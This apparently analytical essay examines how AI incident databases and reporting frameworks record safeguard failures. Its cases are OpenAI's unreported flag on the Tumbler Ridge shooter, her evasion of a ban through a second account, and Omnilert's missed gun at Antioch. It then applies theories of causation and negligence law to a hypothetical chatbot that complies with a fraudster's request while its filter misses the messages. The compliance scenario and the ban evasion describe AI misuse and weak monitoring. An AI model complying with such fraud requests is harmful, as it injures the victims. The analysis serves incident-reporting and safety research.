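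Two official inquiries may establish more. In March, British Columbia's chief coroner ordered an inquest, according to the BC Coroners Service's *Chief coroner’s statement on Tumbler Ridge* (2026). CFJC Today's *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that the inquest will examine how the mental health and public safety systems work together and how the shooter got her guns. Canada's AI safety institute has had access to OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report, according to a news story listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*. Neither the coroner nor the institute appears to have published findings by early December 2026.

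### The AI Incident Database's entry

The title of Incident 1375 refers to OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the RCMP after ChatGPT flagged violent chats. The editor included the case "for the reported AI-mediated flagging and escalation process". The record therefore appears to count the safeguard's failure as the incident.

The rest of the entry describes the harm. The incident date is 10 February 2026, the day of the shooting, although OpenAI made its decision in June 2025. The parties harmed are the school's students, teachers and wider community. Anyone who used the database to chart monitoring failures over time would place this one eight months too late.

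The title also does not distinguish between two systems. The shooter talked to ChatGPT, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) attributes the detection to systems that scan for misuse. The automated part of that safeguard worked, at least on the first account. People then reviewed the flag and decided not to call the police.

The classifier that adds MIT's labels labeled the main cause as human, which fits the staff's decision and the shooter equally well. It labeled the intent as "other". Neither of the more specific labels would suit both, because the shooter acted intentionally and OpenAI's staff presumably did not intend the result.

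The classifier labeled the risk type "governance failure", which falls under socioeconomic and environmental harms. That label is defensible, since the company had a poor rule for when to call the police. But few people looking for a school shooting would look in that category, and filtering the database for malicious use or AI system failures would miss the case. A reader who already knew roughly what had happened could find it by searching the text for "flagged" or "RCMP".

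### The OECD's two entries

The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for the same shooting, and they describe it differently. *OpenAI Detected Violent Intent in ChatGPT User Before Canadian Mass Shooting* gives the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", its business function as monitoring and quality control, and the people affected as the general public. *ChatGPT Misuse Linked to Canadian School Shooting Prompts Calls for AI Safety* gives the tasks as content generation and chatbots, and the people affected as children.

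The incident monitor builds its entries automatically from news stories, so the split into two entries more likely reflects what different articles emphasized than an analysis of what each AI system did. Two entries could still be justified, since the shooter used one system and another monitored her, but the explanation in the detection entry mixes these roles. It relies on both the shooter's use of ChatGPT to discuss violence and OpenAI's detection and decision-making, which it places in the "chain of events".

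The misuse entry is inconsistent about how close the link was. Its AI-generated explanation first describes the use of ChatGPT as "directly linked" to the deaths but ends with the conclusion that AI use "indirectly led" to the harm. As with the OECD's reporting form, a reader can't safely take "direct" to mean that the system contributed more to the harm.

Both entries class the shooting as an incident and record deaths, so anyone who adds up the monitor's fatal incidents will count it twice. Filtering by task prevents the double count, but a researcher who selects anomaly detection will find a case in which the detector raised a flag and people decided what to do about it. Unless the researcher reads the summary, the case will look like any other detector failure.

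The second account is missing from both OECD summaries and from the AI Incident Database's description. Its use may be the clearest safeguard failure in the case. OpenAI can argue that its staff applied the June 2025 threshold correctly, but it banned this user for misuse and she came back without the company noticing. A reader looking for cases of people evading bans would have no reason to open any of the three entries.

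### Why the stress test discarded the case

Gomez and colleagues list the shooting as "Failed escalation of credible risk signal" in their stress test of reporting criteria. They discard it because AI was "a potential detection channel, not in the causal chain". Causation is their first criterion, so an assessor rejects the case before considering how many people died.

Such a rule makes sense because companies scan enormous numbers of conversations, and some people who commit crimes will have used a monitored chatbot beforehand. If AI counted as a cause whenever a warning was missed, a large share of ordinary crime could end up in AI incident databases. The framework is also meant only for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, so a case it excludes may still matter a great deal to Canada.

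But the rule is in tension with the paper's own argument. Gomez and colleagues warn of a "detection asymmetry", in which AI developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger before it causes harm, and have the least incentive to report it. Tumbler Ridge is close to a textbook example, since OpenAI had chats that the police did not. The paper uses this asymmetry to argue for mandatory reporting, yet its framework would exclude a case where a developer saw a warning and did not report it.

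Because the causal question comes first, an assessor using the framework also never considers whether the case belongs to a pattern. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, did raise that question in March 2026, when he told OpenAI to reassess whether the RCMP should see each message it had flagged in the past year. If the same threshold had kept other dangerous users from being reported to the police, those cases would share a root cause, which the fourth criterion is meant to catch. An assessor following the steps in order would have discarded each case before reaching that criterion.

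A better limit would include missed warnings only when a system had flagged a specific person and someone had decided how to respond. This would exclude crimes by people whose chats nobody had noticed but still include Tumbler Ridge. Like a duty to report every miss, though, it would reward companies that did not look for warnings.

The verdict also depends on what ChatGPT wrote back. The paper assessed regulation as it stood in April 2026, and the press reports about the chatbot's advice came out in September and November. If the logs match those reports, it will be much harder to argue that AI was only a means of detection. Even then, the case might not escalate, because advice about ordinary firearms would not trigger immediate escalation and the usual route requires severe harm that also spreads across borders.

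The table shows what someone would find by searching for either kind of case.

| Record | Event treated as the incident | Search for monitoring failures | Search for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | OpenAI's failure to alert the police | Found by keyword, but not by risk category | Missed under "malicious actors and misuse" |
| OECD, detection entry | A detection that led to no police report | Found under anomaly detection | Missed by title and task |
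| OECD, misuse entry | The shooter's use of ChatGPT | Missed by task, though the summary mentions the warning signs | Found by title |
| Gomez and colleagues | A failed escalation | Listed in the paper, but discarded | Missed |

### Whether OpenAI's decision was a miss

OpenAI's leaders judged in June 2025 that the chats did not meet the company's threshold for reporting, but under the criteria in its February 2026 letter they should have called the police. Applying the later criteria to the same chats would raise a count of misses from zero to one.

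Solomon's request could have the same effect on a larger scale. If OpenAI reapplied its new criteria to a year of flags, it might find many users whom it would now refer. A chart counting those users as misses would make that year look bad only because the criteria had changed.

The new criteria are probably better, since few people planning an attack will tell a chatbot the target, the weapon and the date. But the shooting alone is weak evidence that they are better. OpenAI knows that one user it did not refer went on to kill eight people. To judge the threshold, it would also need to know how many similar users harmed no one, because a looser rule will send the police to more of their homes.

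The AI Incident Database titled its entry after the safeguard's failure, but the June 2025 decision became public only because of the deaths. If the shooter had never acted, OpenAI would still have had a record of the banned account, but journalists would have had no reason to ask about it. Similar decisions about users who hurt nobody are almost certainly missing from the database.

### The gun detector at Antioch

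On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria at Antioch High School, wounded another and then killed himself. The district had a two-year, $1 million contract for Omnilert, an AI gun-detection system, but the system raised no alert on the attacker's handgun.

The district and the company explain this differently. District officials said the attacker was too far from the surveillance cameras, CNN's Amanda Musa reported. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Gizmodo that the weapon was not visible because of where the shooter and the gun were, and denied that the system had failed to recognise it.

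The two explanations agree if no camera had a view of the gun. They conflict if a camera did have it in the picture but from too far away for the software to identify. That difference determines what an editor should record:

- **No camera could see the gun.** The software had nothing to analyse, so there was no demand on it. The failure, if there was one, lay in the coverage.
- **A camera saw the gun from too far away.** There was a demand and the detector missed it, although the vendor might reply that the distance was beyond its range.

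Either way, someone had judged the cameras good enough. Omnilert's software examines footage from a school's existing cameras (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*), so its performance depends partly on choices the school may have made before buying it. A survivor has sued both Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system, Landymore reports for Futurism.

The system did raise an alarm when police and school resource officers arrived with their own weapons, according to a local television report quoted in Techdirt's *Gun Detection Tech Fails To Detect Gun, Prevent School Shooting*. The whole system therefore probably wasn't switched off or broken. It is still unclear whether the software would have recognised the attacker's handgun, because the officers may have been closer to a camera or carried their guns in plain view.

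Other safeguards failed before the cameras did. ProPublica found that police removed two guns from the attacker's home in 2023, which police said belonged to adults there, and that he pulled a knife on a girl at the school a year later. According to Nashville Scene, he was on probation for earlier violence and, on the morning of the shooting, had signed a paper forbidding him to possess guns. Someone writing an AI incident record about the detector would have little reason to mention any of this. The Tumbler Ridge entries are also narrower than the coroner's inquest, which will cover mental health care and access to guns.

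### How the databases treat misses and false alarms

Simple searches of the AI Incident Database find no entry for Antioch, although one may exist under an unexpected title. The database does have entries for Omnilert's false alarm over the Doritos bag at Kenwood and for its false alarm at Parkville. The Parkville case, *Incident 1267*, caused far less harm than the Antioch shooting in Nashville.

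If Antioch really is absent from the database, a school district that looked up Omnilert would learn about its false alarms but not about the shooting in which it raised no alert. The district might then ask for a less sensitive setting, which could make missed guns more common.

A false alarm is easier to record because the system visibly did something. According to the OECD monitor, the Kenwood alert "directly led" to the search and handcuffing. But Omnilert's staff review an alert before passing it to school security, and school officials then decide whether to involve the police. Matthews reports that four students allege in a lawsuit filed in November 2026 that officers detained them at gunpoint after the alert had been cancelled.

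OpenAI's process also had an automated flag, a human review and a decision about whether to involve the police. People did not act on the correct flag at Tumbler Ridge, but they did act on the false one at Kenwood. If human decisions between the flag and the harm rule out AI as a cause in one case, they should also count against its role in the other. Yet the OECD treats the Kenwood alert as a direct cause, while Gomez and colleagues do not treat the detection system at Tumbler Ridge as a cause.

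### Whether a detector should be treated differently from a monitored chatbot

The gun detector's only purpose is to find guns, and a school that pays for it may rely on it when deciding what other protection to buy. A chatbot's main purpose is to answer its users, and the police in British Columbia were not relying on OpenAI to warn them about anybody. A failure to detect is therefore stronger grounds for complaint against the gun detector than against the chatbot, even if the victims suffer just as much.

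The reasoning that Gomez and colleagues applied to Tumbler Ridge would lead to the opposite result. If a detection channel is never in the causal chain, a gun detector can cause an incident by raising a false alarm but not by missing a gun, so nobody could record the failure that schools buy the system to avoid. The OECD's reporting form is better here because it would let someone record the missed gun as a "failure to act".

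A chatbot company also has more ways to contribute to harm than a detector company. The detector at Antioch could only raise an alert or fail to raise one, while ChatGPT could also encourage the shooter or give her useful advice. Calling all of this "OpenAI's failure" would hide the difference between a bad reply and an unreported warning. It would be clearer to record the chatbot's replies, the automated flag, the human review and the ban separately, and to judge each by what it was supposed to do. The flag would then count as a success, the review as disputed, the ban as a failure, and the replies as unknown until the logs are released.

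Whether either case counts as a failure depends on who decides what the system was supposed to do. Omnilert says its technology is designed to identify visible firearms, so by its own description a gun the cameras could not see was outside the system's scope. Under OpenAI's threshold, the company likewise did not have to refer the June 2025 account. Each company can avoid recording a miss by applying a limit it wrote itself. An editor who calls either case a failure is using a different standard, perhaps what a school thought it was buying or what the public expects of a company that has read a threat, and should name that standard in the entry.

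## Whether failing to stop a harm is causing it

Gomez and colleagues discarded the Tumbler Ridge shooting because they thought OpenAI's monitoring could have revealed the danger but did not help to cause it. By the same reasoning, almost no safeguard that misses misuse would count as a cause of the harm. The filter in the chatbot fraud failed to stop the messages, but it played no part in requesting, writing or sending them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a failure can be a cause. Those who think it can must explain why the filter's failure counts as one when so many other people and devices also failed to stop the fraud.

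### The argument that a miss causes nothing

The case for clearing the filter has three premises:

1. A cause is physically connected to its effect.
2. The filter's miss was an omission, because the filter simply did not block the messages.
3. An omission has no physical connection to anything.

If all three are true, the fraudster and the model caused the 200 losses, and the filter failed to prevent them but did not cause them.

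The first premise comes from theories like the one Dowe defends in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*. On this theory, a causal process is the path of an object that has a conserved quantity, such as momentum, and two processes interact when their paths cross and they exchange some of it. A rock thrown at a window carries momentum from the thrower to the glass. If nobody throws the rock, the window stays whole, but no process connects the inaction to the window, so Dowe concludes that not throwing the rock did not cause the window to survive. The third premise follows, since something that never happened cannot carry momentum.

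Whether the second premise is true depends on how the filter works. Some filters receive every message and forward the ones they score as harmless. These are part of the messages' path, so they are physically connected to the losses. Another filter might scan a copy of the traffic and step in only when it detects a scam, so it does nothing when it misses one. Both would fail the victims in the same way, and it would be odd if only one of them had caused the losses. The premise is false for the model, because its failure to refuse consisted of writing the messages.

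A more general problem with the first premise is that many ordinary causes work by taking something away. Someone who cuts a lift's cable makes the lift fall by removing what was holding it up, not by pushing it down. In *Causation by Disconnection*, Schaffer argues that some genuine causes have no physical connection to their effects, and that theories requiring a connection cannot handle them. Dowe agrees that such cases may be very common and counts drowning among them, because holding someone's head under water kills by keeping oxygen out. Applied strictly, the first premise would imply that the killer did not, in the proper sense, cause the death.

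Dowe calls these cases "quasi-causation". An omission quasi-causes a harm if something else caused the harm and the missing act would have prevented it by interfering with that cause. The filter's miss fits this definition, since blocking the messages would have interrupted the fraudster's scheme. Dowe's own examples include someone who has information about a planned terrorist attack in London and does not report it, which resembles the accusation against OpenAI.

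But Dowe writes that the distinction between causes and quasi-causes "only becomes important theoretically, in metaphysics." A quasi-cause can explain a harm, serve as evidence of it and, arguably, carry moral responsibility for it, just as a cause can. So even if the argument succeeds, it is no reason to leave a miss out of a database. An assessor who discards a missed warning needs a practical reason, such as the number of similar cases that would also have to be counted.

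### Producing a harm and making a difference to it

Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, thinks both sides are right because they mean different things by "cause". One event *produces* another if it helps bring the other about through an unbroken series of steps. An event *depends* on another if it would not have happened without the other. Most effects are both produced by their causes and dependent on them, so people seldom notice the difference.

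Hall uses a story about a bombing raid to separate dependence from physical connection. Suzy flies a bomber towards its target, and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Far from Suzy, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. The bombing depends on what Billy did, but nothing physical connects his shot to Suzy's plane or her bombs. Hall calls this double prevention, because Billy prevented the enemy from preventing the bombing.

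Like Billy, the shop manager who turned down the filter's sensitivity prevented a prevention, because the filter would otherwise have stopped the fraud. The losses depend on the manager's decision and the filter's miss, but neither produced them, at least if the filter works by intervening. The losses also depend on the fraudster's request and the model's compliance, which did produce them.

Hall's distinction may also explain why false alarms seem more like causes of harm than missed detections do. The false gun alert at Kenwood High School set off a series of messages and decisions that ended with police handcuffing a student, so it helped to produce the harm. A detector that gives no alert produces nothing, but people may be injured who would have been safe if it had worked. If British Columbia's government is right that one phone call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack, and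 the police would have acted on it, then the deaths depended on OpenAI's decision not to make that call.

Hall suspects that production is the more central idea. People readily accept a producer as a cause but disagree about cases like Billy's. Hall still counts dependence as a kind of causation, partly because people rely on it when they explain events and make decisions. Dependence is more useful for a record meant to help others prevent the next fraud, because it identifies what someone could have changed.

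Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, would accept only some of these cases as causation. Interfering with a preventer counts if it is already at work, but not if it has yet to prevent anything. So a manager who switched the filter off while it was holding back the fraudster's messages would be a cause of the losses, but one who had turned it down a month earlier would not. That may suit some intuitions about the bomber, but it would exclude the decision to turn the filter down, which is the one other shops could learn most from.

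A harm can depend on one event, and that event on an earlier one, without the harm depending on the earlier one. Suppose the fraudster made the messages look like genuine refund notices only because the shop had a filter, and the filter would have blocked them without the disguise. The losses depend on the disguise, and the disguise depends on the filter. But the filter did not cause the losses, because a shop with no filter would have been even easier to exploit. In a similar example from Hall, Billy runs to stop Suzy from breaking a window, but trips and fails. The breakage depends on the trip, and the trip depends on Billy's having set out to stop her, but setting out to stop her did not help to break the window. An investigator working backwards one step at a time therefore has to check each early event directly against the final harm.

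### The but-for test

That comparison is the but-for test. An event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. In the chatbot fraud, the losses needed the attempt, the model's compliance and the filter's miss:

- If the fraudster had not asked for the messages, there would have been no fraud.
- If the model had refused, there would have been no messages to send.
- If the filter had caught the messages, they would never have reached the fraudster.

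All three events pass the test, so it can't be used to choose among them. They are also not the only candidates, because the losses depended on the manager's setting, the filter firm's training data, the messaging service and the victims' decisions to pay.

Many philosophers accept the "egalitarian" idea of causation that Bebb and Beebee describe in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*. On this view, everything an effect depends on is equally one of its causes, so the electricity reaching a laptop causes an email to go out just as much as the person who presses "send" does. A taxonomy that allows several causes can follow this view, but one with a single field for the main cause needs some other basis for choosing it.

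The test can also exclude too much. Suppose the fraudster had an equally good chatbot open in another window. If the shop's model had refused, or its filter had blocked the messages, the fraudster would have used the other chatbot and the same 200 people would have paid. The fraudster's attempt still passes the test, but the model's compliance and the filter's miss both fail it. In a real case, the covert operation against the Japanese prime minister apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it.

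The shop's safeguards still seem to have had something to do with the losses, because the messages that victims read came from the shop's chatbot and the other tool did nothing. Concluding otherwise would also give every company the same excuse. If five companies ran equally lax chatbots, each could truthfully say that the fraudster would have gone to one of the other four, so none of their safeguards' failures would count as a cause.

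One way to count the miss as a cause is to describe the harm as exactly as the European Commission's draft does. These particular losses did depend on the miss, even if very similar ones would have followed without it. But this can also make a good safeguard a cause of harm. Hall discusses the philosopher David Lewis's example of a doctor who keeps a patient alive until 4:12, when the patient would otherwise have died at 4:08. If the time is an essential part of the death, the doctor caused it. Similarly, if a filter stops a fraudster on Monday and the fraudster gets through on Tuesday, Monday's block becomes a cause of Tuesday's losses.

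### A fraudster with another tool

*Causes and Explanations*, by Halpern and Pearl, developed a more systematic way to handle backups. It describes a situation with variables and with equations that determine what would happen if someone changed a variable. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) introduces the method with a forest fire. Lightning, a dropped match and the fire each have the value 1 if they occur and 0 if they do not. If either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, the fire's value is the larger of the other two. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, its value is the smaller of the two.

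The original fraud is like the wet wood. Let A be 1 if the fraudster makes the attempt, C be 1 if the model would comply and M be 1 if the filter would miss the messages. The losses, L, need all three:

L = min(A, C, M)

Changing any one of them to 0 changes L to 0, which is the but-for test again. Now let T be 1 if the fraudster has another tool to hand:

L = min(A, max(min(C, M), T))

With every variable at 1, changing M to 0 leaves L at 1 because the other tool is still there.

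Halpern and Pearl's definition can still count the miss as a cause. Roughly, an event is a cause if the harm would depend on it after some change to the other facts, with further conditions to ensure that the event, not the change, accounts for the harm. If T is set to 0, as if the fraudster had no other tool, the losses depend on the miss again. The definition can count the model's compliance as a cause in the same way.

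In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an event's degree of responsibility for a harm as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the harm depends on the event. An event that is not a cause has a degree of 0. In an election won 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility for the result is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so each winning voter's degree is 1.

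In the original fraud, k is 0 for the attempt, the compliance and the miss, so each gets 1/(0+1) = 1. If the fraudster has another tool, k is 1 for the compliance and the miss, so each gets 1/(1+1) = 1/2. If the fraudster has four other tools, k is 4, because all four would have to disappear, and the compliance and the miss each get 1/(4+1) = 1/5.

This simple model has a flaw. If C were 0, the losses would depend on T, so the unused tool also gets 1/2. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem in a story where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's arrives. The simplest model makes both throws causes. Their solution is to add variables for whether each rock actually hits the bottle. In the fraud, we can let S be 1 if the shop's chatbot supplies the messages and U be 1 if the fraudster uses the other tool:

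S = min(A, C, M)

U = min(A, T, 1 − S)

L = max(S, U)

The fraudster uses the other tool only if the shop's chatbot does not supply the messages. The chatbot did supply them, so U is 0, and the definition no longer counts the unused tool as a cause.

The detailed model also changes the miss's degree of responsibility. We may hold U at its actual value of 0 without counting that as a change. The losses then depend on the miss, so k is 0 and the degree of responsibility is 1. But this requires us to imagine that the filter blocked the messages and that a determined fraudster, with another tool open, did not use it. Chockler and Halpern allow us to exclude situations that seem unreasonable. If we exclude this one, we have to remove the other tool instead, which makes k 1 and the degree of responsibility 1/2 again.

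| Degree of responsibility | No other tool | Other tool, simple model | Other tool, detailed model, U held at 0 | Other tool, detailed model, holding U at 0 excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster's attempt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model's compliance | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Filter's miss | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The unused tool | Not present | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

These degrees are not shares of the harm. In the original fraud, three events each have a degree of 1, so a database could not use the degrees to divide the 200 losses among the companies.

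When there is another tool, Hall's two concepts treat the filter's miss differently from the model's compliance. The compliance still produced the losses. The filter merely failed to step in, so it produced nothing, and the losses no longer depended on it. The miss therefore seems to be a cause in neither sense. Halpern and Pearl's definition treats the compliance and the miss alike, which seems more reasonable, since the messages could not have left the shop's system without both.

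Halpern accepts that two people who agree on the definition can still get different answers because they chose different models. There may be no single right model. Halpern considers this an advantage, because the argument is then about which model better represents the world. For the fraud, the detailed model is better than the simple one, since a tool that nobody used did not contribute to the losses. The choice between 1 and 1/2 depends partly on whether blocked fraudsters usually give up or go elsewhere. A company may see some of them return under new accounts but will seldom see them go to a competitor.

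#### Responsibility and what someone knew

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know all the relevant facts. Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person could have expected their action to carry, given what they knew before acting.

Suppose the shop's manager is about to turn the filter down. The manager thinks there is a 90 percent chance that no fraudster will try the chatbot, a 6 percent chance that one will try with no other tool, and a 4 percent chance that one will try with another tool to hand. If we use 1/2 for the last possibility, and assume that the filter would have worked at its old setting, the degree of blame is:

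0.90 × 0 + 0.06 × 1 + 0.04 × 1/2 = 0.08

If recent frauds at other shops meant that the manager should have expected an attempt half the time, with the same mix of fraudsters, the figure would be 0.30 × 1 + 0.20 × 1/2 = 0.40. Chockler and Halpern make the same distinction for a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its side effects. The doctor's blame may be 0 based on what the doctor knew but high based on what the doctor should have known. The formula does not determine which basis to use.

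### Everyone else who failed to stop the fraud

If the filter's failure to block the messages was a cause, many other failures seem to be causes too. The victims' banks could have stopped the payments, and staff at the messaging service could have read and deleted the messages. The shop could have bought a second filter, and a retired police officer in another country could have phoned all 200 victims to warn them. Any of these actions would have prevented the losses, so each omission passes the but-for test when the fraudster has no other tool.

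Beebee (2004) gives the example of Flora, who usually waters her neighbour's orchids but stops, and they die. Most people would say that Flora's failure to water them caused their death. But the orchids would also have survived if another neighbour, or someone on the other side of the world, had watered them. If that is enough to make an omission a cause, those people's failures to water the orchids were causes too. Structural models don't solve this problem on their own, because somebody has to decide which omissions to include as variables.

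A common answer is that people pick out the omission that departs from what they expected. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people judge causes by thinking about alternatives to what happened, and that norms affect which alternatives seem relevant. They count both what usually happens and what ought to happen as norms. We readily imagine the filter blocking a scam, because it was built to do that, but we have no reason to imagine the retired officer making 200 phone calls.

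In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) extend structural models of causation by ranking situations according to how normal they are. An event is a better candidate for a cause if the situation without it would have been more normal. A working filter is more normal than a stranger who warns every victim, so the filter's miss is a much better candidate for a cause than the stranger's silence.

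Beebee objects that norms cannot make something a cause. Two people might agree on every fact about a drug but disagree about whether its maker should have foreseen the side effects. If norms were part of causation, the maker's failure to warn patients would be a cause for one of them and not for the other. Beebee concludes that omissions are never causes, though they can explain why something happened, and that norms only affect which explanations seem worth giving. Someone filling in a database does not have to resolve this, because they rely partly on a norm to choose which omission to record, whether the field is for causes or explanations.

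Beebee also considers choosing which omissions count as causes without appealing to norms, by asking how easily the missing act could have happened. Flora might realistically have done the watering, unlike a stranger. But this test favours the worst offenders. If a drug company almost never tests its products, it had little chance of discovering a side effect and warning patients, so its failure to do so would not count as a cause. By the same logic, the record could leave out a company that never considered installing a filter but not one that nearly installed it.

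### An experiment with a backup

Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, tested whether expectations affect which omissions people call causes. In one experiment, they recruited 82 Americans online and analysed answers from 65, after excluding people who failed a reading check or gave unusable responses. Everyone read about a machine that broke down because neither Janet nor Kate had oiled it. Janet was supposed to oil the machine in both versions of the story. Kate was her backup in one version, but nobody expected her to oil it in the other. Participants then said whether each woman's failure had caused the breakdown.

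| Share who said the failure caused the breakdown | Kate was the backup (37 people) | Nobody expected Kate to act (28 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Janet's failure | 95% | 96% |
| Kate's failure | 92% | 21% |

Kate did the same thing in both versions, and if she had oiled the machine, she would have saved it in either one. Only others' expectations of her changed, but the share of participants who called her failure a cause fell from 92 to 21 percent. Nearly everyone called Janet's failure a cause in both versions, even when Kate was the backup, so participants readily accepted two causes.

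The filter in the chatbot fraud was a backup for the model's refusal, so people would probably call both failures causes. This extrapolates from a small experiment about people with an imaginary machine, and readers may expect different things from software. Participants may also have called Kate's failure a cause because they wanted to blame her, in which case the result would be more about blame than causation. Henne and colleagues acknowledge this objection to earlier studies, and their experiment does not rule it out.

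In a follow-up experiment with 136 people, a sentence added to the story said that Kate's failure "allowed" the machine to break down, and participants later had to recall the verb. When Kate was the backup, 71 percent wrongly remembered a form of "cause", compared with 48 percent when nobody expected her to act. So if an editor writes that a filter "allowed" a fraud, many readers may still remember the filter as the cause.

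### What the safeguard owed

An editor who names the filter's miss as *the* cause of the fraud is claiming that the fraud would not have happened if the filter had worked, and that the filter should have blocked the messages. Logs and tests can help check the first claim, but the second requires a standard for what the filter should block, and the choice of standard can change which cause the editor records.

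If the filter firm promised to catch every scam message, the miss broke that promise and stands out as a cause. If the firm promised to catch 95 percent and did, no single miss broke the promise, even though each one let a message through. An editor who judges the filter by the firm's promise might pass over the filter and blame the shop for relying on it. A victim who assumed that a shop's chatbot would never help a fraudster would apply a different standard. The recorded cause for Antioch and Tumbler Ridge likewise depends on whether the editor accepts the limits that Omnilert and OpenAI set for themselves.

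Judging by what is usual can also lead to the opposite answer from judging by what is right. If hardly any shops put filters on their chatbots, an editor who looks only for departures from common practice will name the fraudster alone, while one who thinks a shop ought to protect its customers will also include the missing filter. The second approach is better for a public record, because otherwise a whole industry could keep a missing safeguard out of the records by never installing it. But the editor then has to say where the obligation comes from, whether that is a contract, a published safety policy, a legal duty to protect customers or the editor's own view of what a careful shop would do.

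## Proximate cause when a wrongdoer intervenes

Courts have long had to decide whether someone who carelessly left an opening for a criminal is liable for what the criminal did. In a typical negligence case, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the harm. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and that the breach was also a proximate cause of the harm, a requirement that limits how far liability extends.

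The limit is necessary because so many events pass the but-for test, including ones as remote as the fraudster's birth. Judges narrow them down with several tests that overlap a good deal.

One is foreseeability. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have seen that general kind of harm as a real possibility, whether or not they could have predicted the details. A shop that opens a chatbot to the public can foresee that somebody will try to use it for fraud, even if nobody there would have thought of the staff training story.

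Many courts also ask whether the harm came from the risk that made the conduct careless. In a standard example, an adult hands a loaded gun to a small child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Handing her the gun was careless because she might shoot somebody, so the broken toe falls outside the risk. Similarly, if a fraud filter misses a scam message and the recipient walks into a lamp post while reading it, the miss is a but-for cause of the bruise. But the bruise falls outside the relevant risk because fraud filters are meant to prevent financial loss.

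The hardest cases involve an intervening act, which comes after the defendant's carelessness and also contributes to the harm. A court may decide that the act was so independent that it supersedes the carelessness and releases the defendant from liability. In the chatbot fraud, the obvious candidate for such an act is the fraudster's decision to send the messages, because the fraudster already had them and could still have deleted them.

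### Guarding against other people's crimes

English law does not generally require people to protect one another from criminals. Most exceptions depend on a relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer.

In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for about two hours to get wallpaper. He left the front door unlocked, and a thief walked in and took jewellery and clothes. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable for the theft. His contract with the householder gave him a duty to look after the house while he was alone there, and theft was what locking the door would have guarded against. If the thief's choice had excused him, the duty would not have protected the householder against theft.

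The decision in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) depended on a relationship with the wrongdoers. Boys from a borstal, a type of youth prison, were staying on an island in Poole Harbour with three officers. According to the claim, the officers went to bed and left the boys unsupervised, and the boys escaped on one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide only whether the Home Office could owe the second yacht's owner a duty of care if the claim was true. The court held that the Home Office could, because the officers had control of the boys and an escape was likely to result in damage to nearby boats.

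Lord Reid said in that case that the original wrongdoer remained liable only if the other person's act was "very likely to happen", and that a "mere foreseeable possibility" was not enough. The Court of Appeal quoted this passage in *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), where a council's burst water main had left a house empty and squatters had moved in and damaged it. The court did not make the council pay for the squatters' damage.

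Whether misuse of a chatbot is "very likely" depends on whether one considers a single conversation or many. The chance that any given conversation is an attempted fraud may be tiny, but at least one attempt in a month of traffic is close to certain. A safeguard that covers all the traffic should be judged by the likelihood of misuse across all of it.

The best-known American case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents. The patient killed her about two months later.

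California's Supreme Court allowed the victim's parents to sue the therapists for failing to protect her. It held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The therapist's relationship with the patient created the duty, even though the therapist had never met the victim. The court also held that her safety outweighed the patient's confidentiality. It did not decide whether these therapists had been negligent. California later narrowed the duty by statute to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

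Claimants usually struggle to win without a relationship of either kind. In *Smith v Littlewoods Organisation Ltd* (1987), the retailer Littlewoods had bought an old cinema to redevelop and left it empty. Vandals broke in repeatedly and started two small fires, which nobody reported to the police or Littlewoods. They then started a large one that spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that Littlewoods was not liable, because it did not know about the earlier incidents and reasonable care did not require it to guard the building 24 hours a day.

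In the joint judgment, *Maloco v Littlewoods; Smith v Littlewoods*, the judges reached this result in different ways. Lord Mackay reasoned that the less predictable someone's behaviour is, the more probable the resulting damage must be before a court will call it reasonably foreseeable. Lord Goff reasoned that there is no general duty to prevent third parties from causing deliberate damage.

A later case shows how much can depend on whether the defendant acted or merely failed to act. In *Rushbond PLC v The JS Design Partnership LLP* (2021), the claimant alleged that an architect visiting another empty cinema left a door unlocked, and that intruders got in and started a fire. The Court of Appeal let the claim proceed, partly because the architect had opened up a secure building. The shop manager who turned down the filter resembles the architect. A shop that never had a filter looks more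 like Littlewoods, although putting a chatbot online is doing a good deal more than owning an empty building.

American courts can draw on the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under Section 449 of the second Restatement, if the likelihood that someone else will act in a certain way is one of the hazards that make the defendant negligent, that act does not excuse the defendant, even if it is a crime. The third Restatement reaches much the same result by limiting liability to harms that arise from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful.

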